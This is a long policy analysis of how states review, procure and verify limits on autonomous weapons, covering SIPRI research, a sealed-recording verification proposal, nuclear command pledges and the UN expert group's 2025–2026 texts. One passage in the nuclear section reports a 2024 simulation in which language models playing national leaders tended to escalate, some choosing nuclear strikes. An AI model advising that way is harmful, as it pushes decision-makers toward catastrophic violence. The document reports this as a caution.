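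Even good test results leave uncertainty, and there is no general standard for how much is acceptable. Boulanin says that whether software is good enough if it identifies the correct target 80 per cent of the time depends on the target, the weapon's effects and the surroundings. Tests are also expensive, particularly for countries that buy finished weapons from abroad. Boulanin suggests that governments could let manufacturers run tests under agreed conditions, use simulations, or share the work with allies.

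Boulanin also argues that states should share information about their review procedures, even if they keep individual reviews secret. Governments without a procedure could copy one that works, and experienced reviewers could compare test methods. This would help a government that wants to review its weapons but doesn't know how, though it would do less for one that lacks money or engineers. Allies that shared the tests themselves could save more, but Boulanin expects them to worry about revealing technical secrets and about liability if their results are wrong.

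### What a buyer can demand from a supplier

Companies own much of the evidence that reviewers need, so what reviewers can see depends partly on the contract. In their procurement study, which used Ukraine, the United States and the United Kingdom as examples, Goussac and Boulanin found that militaries were trying to buy AI faster by working more closely with suppliers, releasing products in stages and experimenting with new ways to check them.

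Britain's 2024 procurement model allows at most five years for equipment programmes and three for digital ones. Its default is to deliver a basic version quickly and improve it in use. In Ukraine, military units can choose from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products. The products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review first, but few details of that review are public. The American Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Goussac and Boulanin found it hard to establish how governments were applying their commitments on responsible AI in these faster processes.

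They say buyers can make demands at two stages. Before inviting bids, a military can turn its principles into requirements that are "explicit, testable and contractable". The contract then sets out what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who answers for particular failures. It can also require the supplier to hand over documents for the legal review and to support further assessments as the software changes. An American policy document from 2022 proposed standard contract terms on independent tests, performance monitoring and remedies if a product cannot be used ethically.

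Goussac and Boulanin write that a buyer needs its own engineers or a trusted outside evaluator to check a supplier's claims about test results. In November 2025 Britain launched a pilot of its AI Model Arena, developed with the company Advai. The defence ministry can use it to compare AI models against its own benchmarks for performance, reliability and security.

Goussac and Boulanin offer less guidance on training data and updates. They warn that large datasets make harmful bias hard to find, and that buyers of "AI as a service", which the supplier keeps updating, do not get a finished version to test and certify. They explain when a military lawyer should negotiate clauses on who may inspect the data or approve an update, but they do not propose model wording.

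They recommend that states build their legal duties and AI commitments into procurement rules, publish what they expect of suppliers, and discuss procurement in international talks on military AI. The published expectations should include acceptable error rates, required documents and test procedures. Publishing them would be the most useful of the three steps for a reviewer, who could then compare a product with a standard the government set before it saw the supplier's results.

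### A model retrained after approval

Suppose an army orders a loitering munition that recognises military trucks. The contract allows at most one false alarm per 1,000 civilian vehicles, lets the army test the software on its own images and requires the supplier to report every new version. The lawyers start their review while the army is still writing the specification, as they do in Switzerland. In tests, the software finds 80 per cent of military trucks and just meets the limit on false alarms. The lawyers approve it for open country where the army expects no more than 20 civilian vehicles in the search area. With 20 vehicles there, and if errors are independent, the software would mark at least one civilian vehicle as a target on about one flight in 50.

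A few months later, the enemy starts hiding its trucks under nets. Goussac and Boulanin note that such countermeasures can wipe out an advantage from AI within months, as Ukraine's experience shows. The supplier retrains the model on pictures of netted trucks. The model now finds 90 per cent of them, but it also mistakes farm lorries under tarpaulins for military trucks, and the false-alarm rate rises to one in 100. With 20 civilian vehicles in the area, it would wrongly mark at least one as military on almost one flight in five.

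The new version has the same airframe, warhead and intended target. Countries differ on whether it needs a legal review. The rules below are those reported by Boulanin and by Boulanin and Verbruggen between 2015 and 2017. The last column applies them to the example.

| Country | When a weapon needs another review | The retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | A modification alters its performance or intended use | Needs a review, because performance has changed |
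| Germany | It is "significantly modified" | Depends on whether officials call the change significant |
| Sweden | An authority plans to modify it and submits the project | Needs a review, but someone has to request it |
| United Kingdom | Someone modifies it for a different use | May not need one, because the use is the same |
| Belgium | New information might affect the earlier advice | Needs one if the lawyers hear about the false alarms |
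| Netherlands | Someone requests a review, the reviewers decide to reopen it, or a date set in the approval arrives | Could wait until that date |

Boulanin describes a broader principle that any change to a weapon's design or use that might affect its capability and effects should trigger a review. This principle would cover the example. But Article 36 does not define "new", and Goussac and Boulanin say this leaves it unclear when an updated AI capability counts as new.

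Other changes are easier to classify. If the supplier adds pick-up trucks with mounted guns to the target list, the weapon has a different use and would need a review even under the British rule. If the army moves the munition from open country to a town, the software stays the same and the supplier has no update to report, but the approval no longer covers the mission. Martin Hagström of Sweden's defence research agency told a SIPRI event in 2018 that autonomy works only within the conditions its designers planned for, which he called the "design space", and soon becomes unpredictable outside them, according to Digital Watch. A strike on a farm lorry should also prompt another legal review, since it is new information about what the software does.

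If nobody reviews the retrained model, the old approval stays on file. A commander can obey every condition in it and still run about nine times the risk that the lawyers accepted. The army may not notice, because the figure it probably cares about most, the share of enemy trucks found, has gone up. The commander would be judging precautions and proportionality from an outdated error rate, although the missing review would not by itself make a strike unlawful.

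A full review of every version may be impractical. Sweden's delegation was conducting only two or three reviews a year, and a model that its supplier retrained every three months would need four a year. Several countries have fast-track procedures for urgent needs, but a faster review doesn't produce the missing test data. An approval that set limits in advance might be more workable. Engineers would test each version, release it if it stayed within the limits and send it to the lawyers if it did not.

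In the example, the limit of one false alarm per 1,000 vehicles should have stopped the retrained model. But even requiring the 3,000 or so clean trials calculated earlier would reveal the problem only if the test images included farm lorries under tarpaulins, and testers may not have thought to include them before the enemy started using nets.

### Who checks the reviewers

Boulanin noted in 2015 that weapon reviews had no international oversight or agreed standards. Outsiders usually can't read the reviews. The United States classifies its records, and Belgium and the Netherlands restrict access to officials who need them. Sweden and New Zealand let the public request official documents, though Sweden excludes classified ones.

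Reviewers may also work for the people who want the weapon. The Chief of Defence chairs the Dutch commission, and the head of the organisation that buys equipment is a member. Their membership brings in expertise and makes the armed forces more likely to follow the commission's advice, but it leaves the commission poorly placed to catch a mistake when correcting it would delay an urgent purchase.

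Governments can reply that only a weapon's owner has the access needed for a proper review. Reviewers have to see test failures, plans for use and software code, which Boulanin expected to remain highly classified. This is a strong argument against handing the review to a foreign government, but a weaker one against using independent reviewers at home, who can hold security clearances. A state can also put the job outside its defence ministry, as Sweden has done with its delegation.

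The reply also assumes that the owner has access, but a state that buys AI may not have it. If the supplier keeps the training data and code, the state's lawyers may know little more than the contract allows. Importers can ask for the exporting government's assessment. The Dutch may accept one if that government explains its reasoning or has proved trustworthy before. However, a mistake in the assessment could spread to every country that relies on it.

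Some improvements would not require anyone to show code to a rival. Article 36, a British organisation named after the provision, and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic have suggested automatic follow-up reviews, new reviews when evidence of harm appears, making some results or procedures public, and having independent bodies help enforce compliance. For the retrained model, automatic follow-up would matter most, because the lawyers would see the new false-alarm rate even if nobody in the army thought the update important enough to report.

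## Whether states could verify limits on each other's weapons

A government reviewing its own weapon can order tests and, if its contract allows, read the code, but a rival that suspects a treaty violation can do neither unless the state that owns the weapon agrees. SIPRI's most direct statements on this problem are short and describe obstacles more than solutions.

Boulanin and Verbruggen advised in 2017 that if diplomats ever discussed monitoring research on autonomous weapons, they should concentrate on the later stages of development. Basic research in AI and robotics often serves both civilian and military purposes, which tend to diverge only when developers adapt a product to military requirements. An inspector in a university laboratory could not tell whether a program that recognises lorries would end up in a car or a missile. They call monitoring basic research "challenging from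 a practical perspective" and warn that it could threaten civilian innovation. SIPRI's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation for International Peace and Security* (2020) explores a less intrusive approach, in which scientists, companies and governments work to reduce the risks of new technology themselves.

Their advice directs monitors to the later stages, but that is also when the work moves into secret arms programmes. SIPRI's *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020) is more pessimistic about what monitors would find there. It describes AI as a technology that developers can build into many different applications, which makes it much harder to verify than missiles and warheads. A remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one look much the same from outside. A state also cannot find out whether an opponent's air defences use hand-written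 rules or machine learning unless the opponent discloses it. These judgements come from the literature and expert workshops, since nobody had tried such an inspection.

### What inspectors could measure on a missile

Nuclear warheads give off radiation that inspectors can measure, and AI has no comparable physical signature. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and inspectors could not reliably distinguish the two by their outward appearance. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. As Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, inspectors used radiation detectors to tell which missile was which, with little disruption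 to the missile bases.

The method relied on a property that the Soviet Union could not easily change. Nobody can reprogram a warhead to emit fewer neutrons, or use software to turn one warhead into three after inspectors leave. Inspectors could also identify the missile from a simple neutron count without learning the warhead's design.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the record of nuclear verification systems. The strongest ones, including the system for the 1987 treaty, had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Under a weaker system, international inspectors concentrated for years on the nuclear sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system. The record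 of the strongest systems covers only known violations, but it shows that hostile states can check each other when there is something physical to measure.

To verify limits on autonomy, inspectors would have to measure software, which its owner can copy or replace within minutes. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, write that AI has no equivalent of the neutron measurement. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to translate the inner workings of a neural network into concepts people can understand, but they have not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. Even if they succeeded, inspectors would need access to the network.

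Baker is more hopeful about monitoring the thousands of specialised chips that developers use to train the largest AI models. Inspectors can count these chips, and mechanisms built into them might one day record how developers used them. Baker considers a rule that would require developers to train large models for autonomous weapons in ways that reduce unintended behaviour. This could help with weapons that depend on such models, but much less with a tank-recognition network small enough to train on ordinary equipment. It also would not show whether a person has to approve each attack.

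### The proposal by Gubrud and Altmann

Another approach is to leave the code alone and check the human decision after an attack. The most detailed version comes from Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of experts who want limits on military robots. They consider it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option, and expect states to reject the attempt as far too intrusive. Under their treaty, a person would have to select each target and decide to attack it. The system would work as follows:

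1. **Recording.** When an operator attacks, the control console stores what was on the screen, the operator's commands, and a video of the operator's hands and view of the console. It also stores codes for the operator and the responsible commander. Each might carry a physical key without which the weapon will not work.
2. **Sealing.** The state keeps the part of the recording that runs up to and includes the order to attack. A "glass box", a device whose hardware and software are open to everyone, stores the time of the order and a hash of the recording. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it.
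3. **Matching.** A second glass box on the weapon notes when it fired and stores a hash of the weapon's own data. Immediately after the attack, the console sends its hash and time stamp to this box, which shows that the two were in contact.
4. **Collection.** Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check that the boxes work, and copy the hashes. They do not see the recordings.
5. **Inquiry.** If there is enough evidence to suspect an illegal autonomous attack, the organisation asks the state for the recording. Investigators compute its hash again and compare it with their copy.

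Gubrud and Altmann would exempt some defensive systems, such as those that intercept missiles too fast for a human to react to, provided a person supervises them.

Gubrud and Altmann's treaty would also forbid states to develop or possess fully autonomous weapons, but the glass boxes cannot check compliance with that ban. They rely partly on the large test programmes that such weapons would probably need, which they think would be difficult to hide. This is one of the weaker parts of the proposal, because a test of an autonomous drone may look the same in satellite images as a test of a remotely controlled one, and developers can do much of the work in a simulator.

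### One disputed strike

Gubrud and Altmann call their system a conceptual sketch and do not apply it to a particular attack. To see what it could settle, suppose a drone from one state in the treaty fires a missile at a lorry from another, killing three people. The second state says the drone chose the target itself.

The console recorded the order to attack at 14:03:17, and the box on the drone recorded the launch at 14:03:19. The drone's owner hands over a 30-second recording, and its hash matches one of those the treaty organisation already has.

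The investigators now know that nobody has edited the recording since the attack, that the order came before the launch, and that the drone was in contact with that console. An order given at 14:03:21 could not have caused the launch. They can also see what the operator saw, so the recording is much more useful than a log that only records a human's approval of the strike. If the software outlined the lorry and the operator pressed the button a second later, investigators can ask whether that was a real decision. Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to have enough information to tell civilians from combatants without relying on the machine's assessment, and the recording would help to show whether they had it.

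A matching hash does not prove that the recording was genuine when it was sealed. The owner could let software choose the targets and feed the console a fake video of someone pressing a button. But the owner would have to do this before the glass box sealed the recording, and with the right lorry on the screen, which is much harder than editing a video weeks later. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave an order.

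A drone without a glass box is a bigger problem. The treaty would require states to register all their remotely operated weapons, but if a state used an unregistered drone, the organisation would have no hash for it and the state could deny owning it. Investigators would have to establish who had launched it. If they managed that, the missing record would prove that the state had broken the registration rule, but not that the drone had flown without a human pilot.

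The system also works better for weapons that return from an attack. A drone that fires a missile and flies home brings its glass box back, but a loitering munition destroys itself when it strikes, so the console may hold the only surviving record. That record can show that someone gave an order, but not whether the munition attacked only after receiving it.

The amount of data would not be an obstacle. An army that used 5,000 drones a day would produce about 1.8 million records a year. At 40 bytes for each hash and time stamp, a year's records would take up about 73 megabytes, less than many phone apps. Checking the boxes would take far more effort, and inspectors would probably have to check only a sample.

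Verification would be hardest in war. A state might keep inspectors away from the front, or refuse to release a recording that showed an enemy how good its cameras were. Gubrud and Altmann would let states reveal only selected parts of a recording, which might reassure some of them. But a government that had decided to break the treaty could switch the boxes off. Inspectors could then tell roughly when the records stopped, but would learn little about what happened afterwards.

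### Which limits leave evidence

A treaty could limit things other than the human decision. The table compares four possible limits by what an outsider could find out about each. The comparison is an illustration based on the obstacles described so far, not a SIPRI assessment.

| What the treaty limits | Evidence an outsider could obtain | What would remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A capability: no weapon that can select and attack targets alone | Code, if the owner shows it or someone captures a working weapon; signs of a test programme | Whether other copies of the weapon run the same software |
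| A type of target: no autonomous attacks on people | The weapon's sensors and warhead; what it hits over many strikes | Whether the software aimed at a person or hit one by mistake, or a human chose the target |
| A place or duration: no autonomous use in towns, or for longer than 20 minutes | Wreckage, videos, satellite images and radar tracks; the size of the battery or fuel tank | Whether the weapon was operating autonomously at the time |
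| A human decision: a person approves every attack | Sealed recordings, if the owner cooperates | What happened in unrecorded attacks, and how carefully the person decided |

Limits on hardware are generally easier to verify. A munition whose only sensor detects radar signals cannot search for people, whatever its software. A treaty could allow autonomous attacks only by munitions of this kind, and inspectors could examine the sensor. They would learn less from finding a camera, because remotely piloted drones need one too.

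Broad limits are also easier to check than narrow ones. Gubrud and Altmann write that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be straightforward to verify, since most of them have no room for a crew. But it would also cover the remotely piloted drones that many armies now depend on, so few governments would accept it.

The same trade-off applies to limits on place and time. SIPRI suggests that states could agree to keep autonomous reconnaissance systems out of some areas, or limit how long they operate. Outsiders could verify compliance only if the limits also covered remotely controlled systems. Otherwise, a state caught with a drone in a forbidden area could claim that a pilot was flying it.

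Machine learning might help inspectors a little. SIPRI expects it to let more people analyse satellite images, including people outside the intelligence agencies of powerful states. But the software would need good examples of violations to learn from, and a state that was cheating might try to fool it. A government accused on the basis of its output could also object that the software is a "black box" whose reasoning is hard to explain.

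### Bans that nobody can fully check

Some critics argue that a ban without verification would bind only scrupulous states. Baker explains that this could undermine a treaty because, if cheats are unlikely to be caught, states have less to fear from cheating and more reason to do it before their rivals do. Gubrud and Altmann concede that some autonomous weapons, such as swarms that attack warships or other major weapon systems, could be so valuable that states might secretly prepare an autonomous mode for weapons they had declared to be under human control.

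SIPRI mentions the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention as an example of a treaty without a verification protocol. Its history shows the risk of such an agreement, because the Soviet Union joined it and continued to run a large secret biological weapons programme for years.

Other treaties support the opposite view. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, fragments that X-rays cannot detect, and blinding lasers, although these bans have no compliance measures. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions go a little further, requiring governments to report on the banned weapons they are eliminating and to punish violations at home, and providing for inquiries into suspected breaches. A network of non-governmental researchers also monitors both treaties, and Gubrud and Altmann regard it as the landmine treaty's unofficial verification system.

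The comparison with autonomous weapons is only partly convincing. A surgeon can recognise some forbidden injuries, and a clearance team can dig up a mine, but an autonomous strike leaves the same wounds as one that a human ordered. Blinding lasers never became essential to any army, while autonomy can help weapons work despite jamming. Even a respected treaty can lose members when states think they need the weapon it bans. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states announced in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. Better verification would not have kept them in, because they were withdrawing openly.

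A ban that binds only scrupulous states would still matter, because those states also buy, sell and review weapons. Their military lawyers would have a clear rule to apply, and their export officials would have grounds to refuse a sale. Gubrud and Altmann also propose making soldiers and citizens responsible for refusing to take part in violations and for reporting them. An insider can know which mode a weapon was in even when no inspector could find out.

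A ban therefore needs stronger verification when states would give up more by obeying it. Gubrud and Altmann consider their measures sufficient for a ban on fully autonomous weapons that attack people or targets of no strategic importance, and expect a ban on strategic weapons to need stronger ones. The distinction is sensible, because a state that obeyed the first kind of ban while its enemy cheated would probably lose less. "Sufficient" seems too strong, though, since a state could easily use unregistered drones.

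In 2020, SIPRI recommended that states begin with confidence-building measures, which increase openness and reduce misunderstandings without limiting any weapon. States could publish their policies on military AI and their guidance on testing, name an official whom other governments can contact, give general information about research projects, and announce exercises that might look threatening. Fujimoto and Benz also think that it may be too early for arms control on AI and that confidence-building could come first.

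A scenario from one of SIPRI's workshops shows how this might help. Sensors near the Russian naval base at Murmansk detect an unknown underwater object, and Russia puts its forces on high alert. The United States notices and does the same. The object is a surveillance vehicle that belongs to an American ally, which has lost control of it and told nobody. A phone call could have prevented the crisis without anyone inspecting the vehicle's software.

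Rules on conduct could go further. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* suggests building on a 1972 US–Soviet agreement on preventing incidents at sea. For example, if a rule required uncrewed vessels to keep a certain distance from another navy's submarines, that navy could sometimes observe whether they did.

But a government chooses what to disclose, and a published policy does not show what its forces do. The American directive on autonomy, which SIPRI offers as a model for other states, describes what the Pentagon requires of its weapons but not how a particular drone is configured. States can also easily reverse voluntary measures. The best argument for starting with them is that, in Baker's history, the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of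 their intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for their long-range ones. Openness about military AI might develop the same way, but only if governments later agree to measures that others can check.

### Human control of nuclear launch

Almost nobody argues publicly for letting a machine start a nuclear war. Participants in SIPRI's workshops disagreed about many uses of AI, but all were uncomfortable with fully automating nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders order a launch. They thought this would be morally wrong and would greatly increase the risk of accidental war. In 2020 SIPRI thought states might agree to prohibit full automation.

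Several nuclear-armed states have made pledges about human control over the use of nuclear weapons. According to SIPRI, France, the United Kingdom and the United States set out principles in a joint paper in 2022, and the American and Chinese presidents stressed human control at a meeting in 2024. France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States also endorsed a 2024 document on military AI that mentions human control. Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had not taken a clear official position, although the commander of Russia's missile forces had called it "currently impractical" to replace humans in the decision to use nuclear weapons.

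SIPRI mainly criticises these governments for not specifying which actions must remain under human control. A president decides at the end of a long process in which sensors detect a possible attack, analysts assess it and advisers present options. A pledge that covered only the final order would allow software to do all the earlier steps. The American pledge of 2022 covers actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

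The earlier stages matter because the person at the end may have very little time. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired cruise missiles at a base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Someone in that position would find it hard to question what the software reported. There is also some evidence that AI advice could be dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 experiment in which five language models acted as national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. The experiment is a reason for caution, but it tested general-purpose models in a game, so it doesn't predict how military systems would behave.

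Some governments without nuclear weapons object to the pledges for a different reason. Their officials have said privately that insisting on human control might make it seem legitimate for humans to use nuclear weapons. SIPRI reports that an American-led declaration on military AI left out the principle of human control because of this objection.

The pledges are even harder to check than limits on conventional weapons. Inspectors would have to read a command system's code to verify that it has no automatic mode, and SIPRI thinks no nuclear-armed state is likely to allow that. Its later report calls for clearer definitions, technical standards and declarations, but offers no method of inspection. The Gubrud–Altmann approach would not help much either, because a sealed recording is useful only if someone can still hold an inquiry after the attack.

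Public statements are unusually poor evidence of whether a state has an automatic launch system, because a government could claim one it lacks or deny one it has. A state that fears a surprise attack on its leaders may want its enemies to believe that its missiles would launch anyway. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimetr to make retaliation possible even if an attack had killed its leaders, and SIPRI notes unsubstantiated statements by Vladimir Putin that it might be active again. Governments have some reason to avoid automatic launch, since none gains from a false alarm that starts a nuclear war, but SIPRI warns that an insecure state such as North Korea might still be tempted to adopt it.

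Limits on how states deliver nuclear weapons would be easier to verify. SIPRI suggests an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which might have to include everything that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional weapon. Inspectors would again need to see a vehicle's software if the ban depended on whether the vehicle was autonomous. But if the ban covered all nuclear-armed drones and uncrewed submarines, they could look for crew quarters and measure neutrons, much as they did with the SS-20. Russia would have to give up Poseidon, the nuclear-armed underwater drone it is reportedly developing. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, so there is no longer an obvious treaty to add such a rule to.

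## How the assessments have entered arms-control talks

SIPRI wrote much of this research for diplomats, and parts of the texts they have since drafted resemble it. The diplomats may have taken these ideas from SIPRI, but they may also have found them elsewhere, or SIPRI may have picked them up at the talks. A citation would show only that a drafter knew of a study. Showing that the study changed anyone's mind would take something like a delegate's statement that it had led a government to alter a proposal.

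Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026, said its main text combined states' proposals with the group's earlier work. He thanked the ICRC, civil society and academia but did not name SIPRI, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The December 2025 draft cites no research, so SIPRI's absence from it means little.

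### The rolling text

In November 2023 the CCW's parties gave the GGE three years to formulate, by consensus, the elements of an instrument, without deciding in advance whether it would be legally binding. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft in 2024 and kept revising it, so diplomats call it the rolling text. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has five parts, which cover what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system, how IHL applies, prohibitions and limits on use, measures such as testing and legal review, and accountability. Delegations treated every part as provisional until they had agreed on the whole.

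The draft follows the two-tiered approach. It would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and it lists restrictions for the rest. Bruun worked out such an approach in her 2024 study for SIPRI, but SIPRI did not bring the idea to the talks. Bruun and colleagues cite that study and a GGE report from May 2023, eight months before SIPRI's scenario exercise, as evidence of growing support for the approach.

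### What became of the 2017 advice

Boulanin and Verbruggen advised the GGE in 2017 to discuss functions instead of "full" autonomy, to examine how autonomy changes human control, and to use case studies.

The December 2025 draft is consistent with SIPRI's advice on functions. It characterises an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages a target without an operator's intervention. The draft does not mention "full" autonomy, and a weapon still counts if a person has set its target parameters beforehand. But the 2012 US directive had defined autonomous weapons by their selection and engagement of targets five years before SIPRI's study.

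States still disagreed over definitions despite the focus on functions. In 2025 India, Japan and Singapore wanted the characterisation to cover only weapons that perform all three functions, because they thought that omitting identification might extend it to guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that listing identification separately could narrow the scope too far. Bruun and colleagues conclude that these seemingly technical disputes reflect states' interests in which weapons a future instrument would cover.

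Human control became central to the talks, but diplomats and campaigners were already discussing it before 2017. The advice on case studies is easier to trace, though mostly outside the GGE's formal work. Government advisers worked through fictional weapons in SIPRI's 2024 exercise, and UNIDIR has published scenarios for states to use. The GGE organized its 2024 and 2025 meetings around readings of the draft, which contains no case studies.

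### The control measures of 2020

The draft resembles the 2020 study by SIPRI and the ICRC more closely. The comparison below is not SIPRI's own.

| Type of control in the 2020 study | Closest measures in the December 2025 draft | What the draft leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon | Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements; a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a self-destruct mechanism, or both | Any figures, or a requirement that users can always call off an attack |
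| The environment | Operation within a defined perimeter | Any mention of barriers, warnings or keeping civilians out |
| Human supervision | Training, understandable interfaces and a responsible chain of command | A requirement to supervise the weapon during an attack, even one on people |

The last row contains the biggest departure, since Boulanin and colleagues thought that supervision or direct control would probably always be necessary against people. The draft includes a restriction to "military objects", which would exclude people if read literally. But lawyers normally use the term "military objectives", which can include soldiers, and the draft does not specify which is meant.

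The wording on targets, duration and area is very close to the ICRC's May 2021 call for limits on types of target and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use. The ICRC co-wrote the 2020 study and takes part in the talks, so if SIPRI's analysis reached the draft, it most plausibly did so through the ICRC. However, the ICRC had been working on human control for years before the study, and similar wording cannot show how much SIPRI contributed.

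Under the draft, states should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its "mission parameters" without a human, including through real-time machine learning. This is weaker than the ban on learning after activation that had the most support in SIPRI's 2024 exercise. The draft doesn't define mission parameters, so a munition that kept adjusting how it recognised tanks might comply if it stayed within its area and time limit.

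### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

The draft calls the human role "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase In den Bosch introduced to reconcile the two sides of an old dispute. Some states had argued for "meaningful human control", which Bruun and colleagues take to imply constant, analytical decision-making by a person. Others held that the human involvement required depends on the circumstances, a view that eleven European governments set out in a working paper in August 2025. The eleven included Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, which had helped fund SIPRI's 2017 study.

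Their position is compatible with SIPRI's 2020 study, in which the mix of controls varies with the situation. But the GGE had already recognised the importance of context in its 2019 guiding principles, so it did not need the study for that idea.

Most states endorsed the wording on human control and judgement in 2025 but disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that existing international humanitarian law implicitly requires human control and judgement. The United States regarded them as useful guidance on how to comply with the law, but not as legal requirements. India and Israel had reservations, including uncertainty about whether states would have to ensure control and judgement at every stage from design to use.

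The disagreement would matter if an army launched a munition that could fly for two hours and couldn't be recalled. If existing law requires control, investigators could find the launch unlawful because the army lacked control, even if the munition hit only enemy tanks. On the American view, they would have to show that the army broke another rule, such as the duty to take feasible precautions. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues asked states to clarify whether the law requires control, but by 2025 most states had accepted wording that left the question open.

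### Testing, review and compliance

Under the December draft, states should test autonomous weapons, including through realistic simulations, and conduct legal reviews. They should also act against automation bias and bias in data sets. SIPRI has published on all these subjects, but so have many others, and the terms are too common to trace to one source.

The draft goes further than some national rules on updates by calling on states to review any modification that has a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. The tenfold rise in false alarms in the truck example should count as significant even under a strict reading, so the retrained munition would need a new review although its intended use had not changed. But someone would have to measure the false-alarm rate first, and the draft sets no minimum number of trials or acceptable error rate.

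The draft includes technical testing and weapon reviews but no treaty verification. Each state would check its own compliance, and no other state or inspectorate would have the right to examine a weapon or its records. States would need internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may have violated international humanitarian law. The draft also encourages them to share their review practices, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy.

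### Who wanted to negotiate

The 42 states that declared themselves ready to negotiate in September 2025 wanted to use the rolling text as the basis but did not specify whether the result should be binding. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks, their number passed 70 when a group of African states joined them during the GGE's March 2026 session. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) records that 76 states supported negotiations by the end of the final session in September, including 70 parties to the CCW. Those 70 are about 55 per cent of the treaty's 128 parties, which would be enough to win a majority vote but not to reach consensus.

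On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its third resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States voted against it after voting in favour the year before. The resolution, as quoted by Stop Killer Robots (2025), called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". The Assembly can make such a request by vote, but it cannot override the CCW's consensus rule.

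The previous year's resolution had led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended. They discussed the use of autonomous weapons in policing and their spread to armed groups, which receive less attention in the CCW because it concentrates on the law of armed conflict. Some states also prefer the Assembly because more countries have diplomats in New York than in Geneva. Even so, Bruun and colleagues report that most states considered the CCW the best forum for the time being.

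Governments also discuss military AI more broadly. The third summit on responsible military AI, postponed from September 2025, took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Press reports from the summit said that 35 of the 85 countries present had endorsed its declaration, and that the United States and China had not. The General Assembly also agreed to hold informal exchanges on the subject in 2026. These took place in June, but their outcome remains unclear.

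### The final report of September 2026

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report is not binding, and the United States and Russia still favoured national guidelines over international law, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

The characterisation had changed since December. It now described a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological ...". The system must be able to identify, select and engage a target without its operator's intervention, "in a way that results in loss of life". According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained on the final day that the decisive question was what a system can do, not what its designers built it for.

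SIPRI's dataset similarly grouped weapons by what they can do. On In den Bosch's reading, a sentry gun like the Super aEgis II would seem to count if it could kill without an operator's approval, even if its owner always used the mode that requires a password. Outsiders could then classify the gun without knowing which mode its owner had selected. They would still need to know whether an autonomous mode existed, which SIPRI could not establish from open sources for 31 of the systems in its survey.

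In den Bosch also distinguished between a group of targets that people have chosen, such as a particular enemy formation, and a category of targets from which the weapon chooses. A weapon that searches for any tank in an area would count, but apparently not one that attacks only vehicles in a column picked out by a commander. The distinction would help to classify the Chinese Blowfish drone if its manufacturer published what an attack order contains.

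The new wording also affects SIPRI's comparison of autonomous weapons with AI decision-support systems. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new phrase, "operating together", is looser and could cover separate sensors and software that supply targets to a weapon over a network. Such software might then need a weapon review even though it is not itself a weapon. In den Bosch said that the new words meant the same as the old ones, so lawyers may still have to settle what states intended.

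Human Rights Watch considers the report significantly weaker than earlier drafts and blames changes demanded by Russia, the United States and others. It says the final version dropped references to design and development, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. SIPRI's legal studies rely on traceability.

The December draft did not use any of those last four terms. In January 2026 some participants complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will, WILPF's disarmament programme. Either negotiators later restored the terms and removed them again in September, or Human Rights Watch was comparing the report with an older draft. Either way, the final report's wording was weaker on a point SIPRI had emphasised.

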